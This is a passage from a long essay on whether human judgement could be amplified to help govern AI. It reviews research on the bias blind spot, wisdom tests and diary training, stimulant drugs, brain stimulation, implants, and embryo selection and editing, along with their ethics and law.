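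Mandel and colleagues think much of the blind spot may come from how researchers ask the question. Researchers first tell participants that people show a certain bias, then ask whether the average participant shows it. Someone who believes the researchers will say yes. The statement is much less informative about any particular individual, so participants have more freedom in rating themselves. In line with this, self-ratings varied more than ratings of others in both experiments.

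A conversational effect of this kind would make the blind spot a poor measure of self-deception, but it would not show that people have good insight into their biases. The weak match between how biased people think they are and how biased they actually are is better evidence about their insight, and it does not depend on people comparing themselves with others.

### Wei Dai's self-scepticism

In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, Dai credits self-scepticism and independence, more than exceptional intelligence, for their best ideas. Dai also considers unusually good intuitions as an explanation, but psychologists usually trace these to long experience, and Dai was often new to the field in question.

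The self-scepticism probably came from cryptography, where a designer often cannot prove that a system is secure, and even a proof may depend on a wrong assumption. The flaws are subtle but hard to deny once a colleague points them out.

Dai also had a bad early experience with academic peer review and avoided a university career. A software product then earned enough for Dai to stop paid work before age 30. After that, no employer had a stake in Dai's conclusions, though Dai suspects that competing for status in online discussions causes its own distortions.

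Dai's testimony is limited evidence because it comes from one person. Dai lists the ideas that turned out well, so readers cannot tell how many bad ideas self-scepticism failed to stop. Dai's claim to be less overconfident than other people also rests largely on introspection, which research on the bias blind spot gives good reason to distrust.

Many cryptographers have had the same training without making similar contributions outside cryptography. Dai's answer is that the advantages multiply. Self-scepticism may achieve little without high ability, wide interests and independence. If one researcher in ten had each of these four traits, and the traits were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would have all of them. That would explain why Dai's record is rare, but so would luck. A theory with enough necessary conditions can also fit almost any single career.

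Dai is also unsure what advice to draw from this experience. Few people can spend years in cryptography or give up paid work, and Dai doubts that doing so would reliably make others as self-sceptical. One commenter suggested an easier alternative, training in a field where other people are better than you.

### When careers and convictions are at stake

There is little evidence that better calibration on factual questions changes decisions that affect people's careers or political loyalties. Friedman's officials had nothing to lose by admitting that they didn't know which militant group had killed more civilians. An executive who admits that their confidence in a new AI model's safety has fallen from 95% to 70% may have to delay a release worth billions of dollars.

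Even a perfectly calibrated adviser may have reasons to hide their true estimates. The Brier score rewards honesty, because people minimise their expected penalty only by stating the chance they actually believe. But an adviser who privately gives a plan a 60% chance of success might say 90% to advance their career, because the minister prefers confident people. More training would not change this, but a record of the adviser's past accuracy might. Friedman writes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting such records, for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. Every class he surveyed told him that this kind of feedback was new to them.

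Ideology can also determine which beliefs people think to question. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, senior American officials assumed that their forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards, and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. A calibration course might have taught them to give a sensible probability when asked, but someone would still have had to think of asking. Experts may not learn to question their assumptions from past errors either, since they tend to take full credit for their successes and explain away their failures.

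Myside bias is a further obstacle, since intelligence gives little protection against it. Friedman's result is more encouraging, because officials became more cautious after reading only about other people's mistakes. But they were applying the lesson to neutral facts. A true believer could accept that officials in general are overconfident and still make an exception for their own cause.

Outsiders could help to expose insiders' biases. An AI company could ask both its staff and forecasters with no stake in the company to estimate the chance that each new model will pass an independent safety test, and record their answers. Suppose the staff say 90% on average, the outsiders say 70%, and about 70% of the models pass. The staff would then have evidence of a bias that introspection would probably have missed. The company would need results from dozens of models to rule out chance, so it could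 not use this method to check its beliefs about a catastrophe that could happen only once.

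## Wisdom: definitions, tests and training

A minister can know the limits of their own judgement and still use AI for a bad purpose. Whether a purpose is worth having is a question of wisdom. Psychologists have studied wisdom since the 1980s without agreeing on a definition. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) reports that there are almost as many definitions as research teams.

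### Three accounts of wisdom

Paul Baltes's group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin gave the first formal definition of wisdom in 1990, defining it as expert knowledge about life. In this view, a wise person resembles a chess master, except that life's problems are vague and have no agreed answer. Such a person knows a lot about human nature and about handling difficult decisions, considers people's circumstances and stage of life, tolerates values that differ from their own, and copes with uncertainty.

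In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to agree on a common model. In *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt (2020) describe wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". The metacognition includes recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering several perspectives and adapting the solution to the situation. The moral grounding lies in a wise person's motives, which are to find the truth, to balance their own interests with other people's, and to acknowledge the humanity they share with outsiders.

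Wei Dai focuses on a narrower ability, making progress on philosophical questions. Dai has argued for more than twenty years that these questions are likely to delay progress on AI safety, and thinks some may be too hard for human researchers. For example, a government may one day have to decide whether AI systems can suffer, and what it would owe them if they can. Dai wants more research on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and how people can answer them. One commenter on *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* doubts that philosophers make much progress on their own, and points out that probability theory grew out of games of chance.

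In its introduction to an interview with Dai, the research organisation Forethought glosses the wisdom of AI systems as "their philosophical and strategic competence". This makes strategic competence part of wisdom, but a person can be strategically competent without being wise. A ruler whose only aim is to keep power in the family for ever might see before anyone else that AI surveillance will matter more than the army, predict correctly what rivals will do, drop failing plans, and get everything they want. Strategic competence includes choosing goals, such as leading the world in surveillance, that serve the ruler's deeper aims, but this ruler's mistake is the deepest aim itself.

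The ruler might do quite well by the Berlin criteria, since a tyrant can know a great deal about human nature and use it to control people. The consensus model rules the tyrant out, because they have no wish to balance the family's interests with anyone else's. (In On Wisdom's *Episode 29*, a podcast discussion of the model, one researcher considers whether "evil wisdom" is possible.)

Now suppose a second ruler sincerely wants everyone to flourish, listens to critics, and builds a prosperous country on the labour of billions of AI systems. If those systems can suffer, the result may be a moral disaster that nobody intended or noticed. This ruler has good motives and good habits of thought, so the consensus model gives little reason to call them unwise. They went wrong on a philosophical question, the kind of failure Dai fears.

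### How psychologists test it

In the Berlin test, people think aloud about a stranger's dilemma. In one item, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what someone could consider and do. Trained raters then score the answer on each of the five Berlin criteria. A person who says only that she mustn't would score badly. A person might do better by asking about her culture, reasons and other options, and admitting that an outsider cannot know all of these.

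Self-report scales are much cheaper to administer. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem."

Other tests ask people to recall a recent conflict of their own. Raters can score people's written accounts of the conflict, or people can rate their own thinking during it. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale uses self-ratings, and *Southerners Are Wiser Than Northerners Regarding Interpersonal Conflicts in China* gives an example item: "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect".

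The table shows each test's internal consistency (how closely its parts agree, where 1 is perfect) and its correlation with intelligence. The first four consistency figures come from *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013), and the last from *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*. Dong and colleagues averaged the correlations with intelligence across studies.

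| Test | Method | Consistency | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Raters score answers to a dilemma | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale | General self-report | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale | General self-report | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory | General self-report | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Situated Wise Reasoning Scale | Self-report about one conflict | About 0.9 | −0.10 |

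Only the Berlin correlation is clearly different from zero. If that link is causal, strong amplification would raise Berlin scores by about as much as it would raise forecasting accuracy. But across all the wisdom tests, Dong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 with vocabulary and general knowledge, and only 0.07 with tests such as solving unfamiliar visual patterns. People whose reasoning improved might still need years to learn about life. These results weakly support TsviBT's view that more brainpower should improve wisdom too.

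People who flatter themselves on every item of a self-report scale produce consistent scores, so high consistency does not make these scales trustworthy. Glück and colleagues suggest that truly wise people may even score lower than others, because humility may make them hesitate to claim the great insight that conceited people claim readily. In their study, most people placed themselves in the upper half of the self-report scales, while raters put most answers to the Berlin dilemma in the lower half.

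Scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale also correlate at 0.27 with measures of how much people present themselves in a flattering light. For the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, the correlation is almost zero, perhaps because it is harder to exaggerate about a specific argument than about one's character.

In Glück and colleagues' study, two trained students scored each Berlin criterion, and the correlation between their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. Adding up all ten ratings gave a much more reliable total. However, the researchers only had the resources to transcribe and rate the answers of 94 of their 170 participants.

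The tests also rank people differently. Berlin scores correlated at only 0.23 to 0.30 with the three general self-report scales. If a civil service picked the top tenth of its staff on the Berlin test, only about one in five of them would also be in the top tenth on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, assuming a correlation of 0.25 and scores that follow bell curves. Picking staff at random would give one in ten.

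Reputation provides a rough check on these tests. Glück and colleagues asked people in the Austrian province of Carinthia, through newspapers and radio, to nominate someone particularly wise. The 47 nominees who took part scored higher than other participants on all four tests, but the difference on the Berlin test was no longer statistically clear after the researchers allowed for education and vocabulary. Raters and nominators may both partly mistake educated speech for wisdom.

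Philosophical competence has no comparable test. *Towards the operationalization of philosophy and wisdom* argues that researchers lack definitions precise enough to tell whether an attempt at philosophy has succeeded. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clear and consistent, but still disagree about many conclusions.

### Writing about oneself in the third person

People tend to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, even though they know more about their own. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was famous for judging other people's disputes but managed his own affairs badly. If closeness to a problem makes people reason less wisely, describing it as somebody else's might help.

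*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested this with diaries. In the first experiment, 149 people in Canada, most of them students, kept a diary for four weeks. On days when they had an argument or another notable social experience, they wrote down their thoughts about it. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to write in the third person (someone called Chris would write "Chris feels") and the rest to write in the first person ("I feel").

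A week before and a week after the diary period, participants came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict. Two raters who did not know participants' groups scored the writing for intellectual humility, awareness that things might change, attention to other people's perspectives, and the search for compromise and resolution.

The third-person group improved by 0.13 on the researchers' adjusted scale and the first-person group by 0.02. The difference in improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the evidence depends on how much each group changed. However, participants had completed only about nine of the exercises on average, which is very little training.

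The second experiment lasted a week and had 406 participants online, including a group who kept a diary without instructions about pronouns. All the groups improved this time, by 0.31 for those writing in the third person, 0.16 for those writing in the first person and 0.13 for those without instructions. Nearly half of the third-person group's gain may therefore have come from keeping any diary, or from taking the test twice. The third-person group finished significantly ahead of the other two, though again by a small margin. The final test came only a day after the last diary entry.

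The second experiment repeats the main result, but the same team ran both, and Grossmann and colleagues write that independent replication is still needed before we can be confident in the effect. Raters scored what people wrote, and people's writing may improve without any change in how they behave during an argument.

It is unclear whether the method works for politics. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* describes an experiment in which Americans with polarised views thought about the election of a president they opposed. Those who imagined the situation as a citizen of Iceland showed more humility and were more willing to join a bipartisan discussion than those who imagined it as an American. But *A Heart and A Mind* reports limited evidence of any direct benefit when people used the third person to think about the future of political issues in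 Australia.

Newer experiments in *Awe and Wise Reasoning* suggest that culture also matters. Taking an observer's view may help most in cultures where people see themselves as clearly separate from others. Among Chinese participants, awe improved reasoning about other people's conflicts. A course for treaty negotiators from several countries might therefore need several versions.

### Who counts as wise?

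In 2008, Judith Glück's team asked the Austrian public to nominate wise people. Jörg Haider, a provincial governor and well-known right-wing nationalist, had recently died, and some people nominated those who had been close to him. The researchers would never have considered Haider or his associates wise, and they began to wonder whether they were projecting their own politics onto the concept. If they were, a test of wisdom would partly measure agreement with its designers, and a programme that used the test to select people would spread the designers' values.

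In *Wisdom and value orientations*, Glück, Gussnig and Schrottenbacher (2019) asked people about their own values and those of a very wise person. In their largest study, with 356 participants, people on the left, in the centre and on the right gave a wise person the same top three values: care for one's own group, concern for all people and nature, and freedom to think and act for oneself. People on the right did this even though they ranked security highest for themselves, so they were not simply describing a wiser version of their own side. But they imagined a wise person as more interested in power and achievement than people on the left did.

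A wisdom test may not be neutral even if people agree about these ideals. The same study used a short questionnaire built from the items that best represented what three existing wisdom scales had in common. People with higher scores cared more about humanity at large (a correlation of 0.33) and less about conformity (−0.33) and security (−0.27). People further to the right cared more about security, so an agency that hired by this questionnaire could unintentionally turn away conservatives. Wise people may in fact care less about security, but researchers would have to decide who is wise before they could establish that.

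One reply is to leave out the disputed values and keep the habits of thought. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) finds strong common ground among psychologists' models of wisdom, even though results depend heavily on the definition and test. People who disagree about whether to pause AI development can still agree that ministers should hear the best case against their own plans. An assessor can check whether a policy paper includes that case without deciding which policy is right.

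Some other habits on the raters' list are less safe. Searching for a compromise is unwise if the other side is negotiating in bad faith, and Grossmann (2024) notes in *Wisdom* that researchers are starting to study when features of wisdom do harm. The reply also has a weakness, because a test that avoids disputes about values cannot detect someone who is pursuing the wrong ones. The tyrant could also seek out opposing views, even if only to identify people to arrest.

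### Choosing people for public office

A government that screened candidates for wisdom would face all of these problems. Applicants to an AI regulator would know that it wanted humble, open-minded staff, so a self-report scale would favour those most willing to describe themselves that way. The Berlin dilemmas are harder to fake, but Glück and colleagues warn that intelligent people may answer wisely about an invented life and act much less wisely in their own. Choosing older candidates would not help, since the average correlation between wisdom and age is only 0.04. As with strategic competence, high scores are not evidence of better decisions in office.

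Wise reasoning also varies from one occasion to the next. In the first diary experiment, people's scores before and after correlated at 0.48, so someone two standard deviations above average in one conflict would be only about one above average in the next. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020) argue in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon* that wisdom depends on people's surroundings and is not simply a personal trait. If so, a government could gain more by changing how officials work than by searching for wise individuals. For example, a colleague with no stake in a dispute could review a negotiator's reading of it.

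Training serving officials in wisdom is less risky than selecting officials for it. A diary exercise takes a few minutes, does little harm if it fails, and still lets voters choose whose values should govern. It best suits people who must judge conflicts they are personally involved in, such as a negotiator who has come to dislike the other side. Philosophical competence takes much longer to acquire, so it makes more sense to seek it in a few advisers than to expect it of every minister.

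Genetic enhancement would be much harder to reverse. A commenter on Dai's essay raises the idea of cognitively enhanced clones of people "we consider wise", then objects that they would disagree with those people. Another reply mentions the fear that oppressive regimes would select for obedience. A regime that controlled the test for wisdom could call obedience wisdom, and parents would have no agreed standard for proving it wrong.

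## Drugs, brain implants and genetic selection

Drugs, electrical stimulation, implants and genetic selection could change the brain itself, whereas courses and diary exercises teach people to use the brains they have. A minister can already take a stimulant before treaty talks, and parents can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. But nobody has yet developed a method that adds 30 IQ points.

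### Stimulant drugs

Healthy people who take drugs to think better mostly use methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine or modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. All three drugs affect dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that influences motivation, and norepinephrine, which helps keep people alert.

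Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 studies of people who had slept normally. The studies compared the drug with a placebo, usually within a few hours of a single dose. These are the average gains in standard deviations:

| Drug | All mental tests | Largest gain on one type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.28 (updating what one holds in memory) |
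| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.43 (recall) |
| Dextroamphetamine | No clear effect | No clear effect |

If the gain from methylphenidate carried over fully to IQ, it would raise IQ by about 3 points until the drug wore off. But the gain was on tests of memory, attention and self-control, and someone can improve at all three without getting better at solving hard problems.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task. Participants saw a set of objects, each with a weight and a value, and had to find the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. A government has a similar problem when choosing which AI safety projects to fund from a fixed budget. Twenty projects allow more than a million combinations, so trying them at random is very unlikely to find the best one.

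Forty people aged 18 to 35 took each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. On methylphenidate they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. On dextroamphetamine they moved objects in and out about seven more times per problem. Despite the extra effort, they still found the best combination about half the time, and the average value of their answers fell slightly. Each move also achieved less, as if the problem had been about 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Their first attempts were more random, which suggests that the drugs had made them less systematic.

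People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. The correlation between a person's results on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.55 for modafinil. This is discouraging for AI governance, because the people one would most want to enhance are already good at solving problems. But this was only one small experiment, with one kind of puzzle and fairly high doses.

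The results for chess are slightly better. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues, 2017), 39 men played 15-minute games against a computer program matched to each player's strength. Players on modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine thought for longer and ran out of time more often. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to their results. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores.

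ECNP's press release, *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), focuses on this second result. In it Klaus Lieb, who led the research, compares the gain to having the white pieces in every game. But leaving out losses on time overstates the benefit, because the drugs caused many of those losses. Franke and colleagues also found a gain when they adjusted for the length of each game, so the drugs may still help people who can take as long as they like. That might include an official drafting a strategy over several months, but not a minister in a crisis.

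Recent brain scans suggest why the benefits are so limited. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with more than 5,000 who had not. The two groups differed in brain networks involved in wakefulness and reward, in a pattern that resembled the effect of more sleep, but not in the networks that direct attention. Stimulants were associated with better school grades or test results only in children who had ADHD or slept too little. Doctors and parents had decided which children took the drugs, so the comparison could be biased, but the same pattern appeared when five healthy adults took methylphenidate.

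Stimulants might still help a tired official, such as a negotiator on the third night of treaty talks. In *Multidisciplinary cognitive performance optimization for mission-critical decision makers*, clinicians recommend considering stimulants for nearly every patient without a medical reason to avoid them, because they can help with fatigue, attention and speed. The drugs would bring the negotiator closer to their normal ability, which TsviBT does not count as amplification.

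The drugs could also make self-awareness worse. Kay and colleagues cite earlier research in which able people performed no better on stimulants, or even worse, but believed they had improved. A minister in that state would be more confident without being right more often. Regular use also has medical risks. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026), a review of drugs in chess, lists a racing heart, high blood pressure, insomnia, dependence and, very rarely, psychosis.

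### Electrical stimulation

Researchers have also tried passing a weak electric current through the scalp. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), one or two milliamps flow between electrodes on the head for 10 to 30 minutes, making the nerve cells underneath slightly easier or harder to activate. People often receive it while practising a task, in the hope of learning more from the practice.

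Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, combined 23 trials in healthy adults. In each trial, one group received the current and another received a sham current, and both did the same training. The real current improved memory scores by an extra 0.19 standard deviations. The gain was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on other memory tasks, and the smaller gain could be chance. This looks like the familiar failure of brain training to carry over to unpractised tasks, although the trials were too few to show that the two gains really differ. Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias.

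Other kinds of current have given similar results. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits from alternating current across 56 studies. A newer technique crosses two high-frequency currents to have the most effect where they meet, which can be deep in the brain. *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference stimulation* reports an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations on mental tasks, based on a small number of experiments.

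Like the drugs, stimulation may do most for people who would otherwise struggle. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, it helped people learn calculations if the connections in their brains predicted that they would learn slowly. Stimulation may also worsen one ability while improving another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically, while stimulating another area did the opposite. Anyone can buy a device or build one at home, but the effects are too small to matter much.

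### Brain implants

Implants put the electrodes inside the skull, where they can record from small groups of cells or stimulate them. Doctors already use deep brain stimulation, for example, to ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Other implants record brain activity when a paralysed person tries to move or speak, and a computer turns the signals into cursor movements or words. In 2024 the company Neuralink put a device with about 1,000 electrodes into the brain of a man paralysed below the shoulders, who then played chess on a computer by thinking about moving the pieces.

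These implants restore abilities the patient has lost. They would offer little to a healthy official, who can already move a cursor and speak. To improve the official's thinking, a program would have to take signals from the brain, do something useful with them and send back a result the brain could use. TsviBT points out that nobody knows how to write such a program.

TsviBT has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because nerve cells can learn for themselves how to use a new connection. Long-distance wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. He takes this as a sign that high intelligence depends on fast communication between distant areas, and he suggests adding artificial wires between them.

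TsviBT estimates that a brain implant would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem solving, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Adding more is dangerous because today's electrodes kill more nerve cells than they record from. Electrodes also wouldn't reproduce the feedback signals that natural connections carry, which the brain may need for learning. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections, but he is unsure that it would make either person much better at philosophy.

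The figure of a million is a guess. The comparison with rodents is also weak evidence, because a brain that evolved and grew with more wiring may differ in many ways from an adult brain with wires added. A great attraction of implants is that they could help people already working on AI. In 2026, TsviBT still saw no clear way to get a large gain from implants and expected the need for surgery to slow their spread.

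### Choosing an embryo by its predicted IQ

Genetic selection begins with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs and takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA. Some conditions have a single cause, such as an extra chromosome or the mutation behind sickle cell anaemia, so a test can find them reliably. But IQ depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Companies add up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb.

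Parents can already buy embryo screening from the American company Nucleus Genomics, which says it can test for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, while scientists are divided.

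The likely gain is easy to estimate. TsviBT cites a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. If a couple has ten embryos and picks the one with the highest score, the expected gain over picking at random is:

15 × √0.12 × √0.5 × 1.54 ≈ 5.7 IQ points

The 15 is one standard deviation of IQ. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35, with it. The √0.5 is there because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. On a bell curve, the highest of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

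A gain of 5.7 points would take a child from the 50th percentile to about the 65th. Having more embryos helps less and less:

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 |

With this score, a couple would need several quadrillion embryos to expect a gain of 30 points.

The estimate assumes that any of the ten embryos could become a healthy baby, that the parents care only about IQ, and that the score works for people of their ancestry. Many couples have fewer usable embryos, and scores tend to be less accurate for groups that were rare in the original research.

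It also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers, which is doubtful. Parents with high-scoring genes may also give their children more books and better schools. A score built from data on unrelated people counts some of that advantage as an effect of the child's own genes, but embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same home. If a quarter of the score's apparent effect came from such differences between families, the gain from ten embryos would fall to about 4.2 points.

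Advertised figures can sound much larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, and that organisations question its accuracy. If this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, parents can expect to gain only about half of it, or about 7 points, because without the test they would probably have had a child somewhere in the middle. Even that gain would require a genetic score that explains roughly 19% of the variation in IQ.

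### Why other traits lag behind IQ

If researchers had a score that explained 1% of the variation in some measure of judgement, the expected gain with ten embryos and the same assumptions would be 0.11 standard deviations (√0.01 × √0.5 × 1.54). That would move a child from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

Selecting for IQ might incidentally improve judgement by as much. A gain of 5.7 IQ points is 0.38 standard deviations. If the genetic correlation between IQ and judgement were 0.3, and both were equally heritable, judgement would rise by about 0.11 standard deviations (0.38 × 0.3). TsviBT's decision to aim at IQ therefore makes sense for now, even for someone who mainly cares about judgement.

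Better scores need much more data. Geneticists use this approximation for how much of a trait a score can explain:

share explained = h² × (N × h²) ÷ (N × h² + M)

N is the number of people studied, h² is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from common genetic variants, and M is the effective number of independent stretches of DNA, roughly 60,000. If h² is 20%, it takes data from about 16,000 people to build a score that explains 1% of the variation, and about 450,000 to build one that explains 12%.

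Nobody has tested strategic competence or wisdom in nearly that many people. Many people have filled in personality questionnaires, but the resulting genetic scores are still weak predictors, partly because self-descriptions are a rough guide to behaviour.

In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues found a way to study traits that nobody had measured directly. They took genetic results on how long people stay in education and statistically removed the part that also predicts performance on cognitive tests. They used the term non-cognitive skills for whatever else helps people get through school. These skills were genetically correlated with certain personality traits and less risky behaviour, but also with a higher risk of some psychiatric disorders.

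Researchers could try the same method on other kinds of success, for example by taking genetic data on who reaches senior positions and subtracting the part that IQ explains. The remainder would probably mix some strategic skill with other influences, such as charisma, family connections and ambition. In education, the remainder may include a willingness to do what teachers say.

### Gene editing and stronger methods

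Gene editing could add variants that neither parent has, whereas embryo selection can only choose from the combinations of genes that a couple produces. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, finds a particular stretch of DNA and cuts it so that the cell changes it during repair. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. He had altered one gene to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. A large gain in IQ would take hundreds of edits because each variant has such a small effect, and each edit adds to the risk of damaging the DNA.

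Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by removing a patient's blood-forming cells, editing them and putting them back. They can't remove a brain, so the editing tool would have to reach a vast number of cells inside the skull. According to a 2023 analysis on the reading list of the If Anyone Builds It website, an adult might gain significantly from such editing.

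TsviBT is more doubtful, because many of the relevant genes are active in childhood but not in adults, and some cells would never receive the edits. His "optimistic ceiling" for the method is two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), which would still be strong amplification. But by 2026 he doubted that the effect would be large and was looking for research that could settle the question.

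His preferred methods build up a high-scoring set of genes in the laboratory before anyone makes an embryo. Scientists could edit stem cells many times, keeping only those in which the edits had worked. They could also select the best individual chromosomes and combine them in one cell. A third proposal, iterated meiotic selection, uses meiosis, the process by which bodies make eggs and sperm. In meiosis, a cell shuffles its chromosomes and passes on half of them. Scientists would put cells through meiosis in a dish, select those with the highest scores, combine them and repeat the process. Each round would take the place of a human generation.

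TsviBT calculates that such methods could raise the polygenic score by ten standard deviations. He assumes a correlation of about a third between the score and IQ, so IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. If scientists learn to make cells go through meiosis and keep growing afterwards, he estimates very roughly that iterated meiotic selection would cost $100,000 and take a few months of work.

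The estimate of 50 points depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. If a quarter of the score's apparent effect is due to differences between families, the gain falls to about 38 points. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range researchers have studied. No living person has a score ten standard deviations above the mean, so researchers can't check the prediction against real people.

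A more immediate obstacle is that a laboratory cell with the right genes still can't produce a healthy baby. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA, called epigenetic marks, help determine which genes the cell uses. Eggs and sperm have their own patterns of marks, and an embryo needs both patterns to develop normally. A stem cell grown in a dish has the wrong pattern. Scientists don't fully know what the right pattern is or how to give it to a cell, a step TsviBT calls the main bottleneck. One possible shortcut is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already carry the right marks.

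### Consent, safety and obedience

An adult can decide whether to take a drug or have an implant, but a future child can't agree to genetic enhancement. TsviBT accepts this objection but replies that the same technology could also make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. The child might later be glad of the decision, but still wouldn't have consented to it.

Embryo selection is easier to defend than embryo editing. If the parents had picked a different embryo, this child would never have existed, so the choice has not left the child worse off. With editing, the same embryo could have grown up without the edits, so a person harmed by a mistake would have a real complaint against whoever approved it.

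Children might also suffer from other people's expectations. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, criticises screening companies such as Herasight for pressuring parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A child whose parents selected them in the hope that they would help save humanity from AI would face even greater expectations, and might want a different career.

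The general safety worry is that evolution would probably have made people smarter already if there were a simple way to do it without drawbacks. TsviBT calls this "Algernon's law", after a story about a mouse whose enhanced intelligence doesn't last. He replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous during a famine, but most people can now easily eat more. Evolution also selects for having more descendants rather than for ability in alignment research.

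These reasons suggest that safe gains are possible, but they don't show that any particular change is safe. For example, because non-cognitive skills are linked to psychiatric disorders, selecting for those skills could unintentionally raise psychiatric risk. Parents could also select for low psychiatric risk, but they would give up some of the gain. If they gave equal weight to a score for IQ and an unrelated score, the expected gain in IQ from choosing among ten embryos would fall from 5.7 points to about 4. Mistakes in embryo editing could also pass to later generations. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, notes that the effects of embryo editing on the human species remain unclear, while some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage.

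Fears that oppressive governments would use genetic selection to breed obedient citizens seem exaggerated for today's methods, which would work much more slowly than schools, propaganda and the police. There is no good genetic score for obedience, for the same reasons that there is none for wisdom. Even if a score explained 1% of the variation, and a government forced every couple to choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, average obedience in the next generation would rise by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

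By TsviBT's reasoning, raising a genetic score by ten standard deviations would shift the trait by one standard deviation even if the score explained only 1% of the variation (10 × √0.01). Reprogenetics strong enough to do this could therefore improve judgement before an excellent score for it exists, but it could increase obedience in the same way. Governments are well placed to collect the data for an obedience score, since they run schools and armies that record who follows instructions.

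Supporters of reprogenetics want parents to make these choices, which would remove the most direct form of state control. Some parents would probably still prefer an obedient child, and a government could pay for some scores and not others. TsviBT would like to fund research on misuse and regulation, among other projects. He argues that a project that ignored these questions would be a "defection" against society and would probably fail for lack of money and public support.

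### What the law allows

Roberts and colleagues note that international drug conventions cover amphetamine and methylphenidate, and that national laws control modafinil too. A healthy official generally can't buy any of them legally without a prescription. The World Chess Federation has had an anti-doping code since 2014.

The law on embryo screening varies widely. The United States has no federal law limiting which traits clinics may test for, so companies can sell IQ predictions there. In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the fertility regulator has approved.

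Rules on editing are much stricter. Britain and China prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and a European convention on biomedicine forbids its members to make genetic changes that children would inherit. British law also requires clinics to use eggs and sperm from people's ovaries and testes, which rules out making a baby from eggs or sperm grown in a laboratory. The stronger methods would therefore be illegal there even if scientists solved the epigenetic problem.

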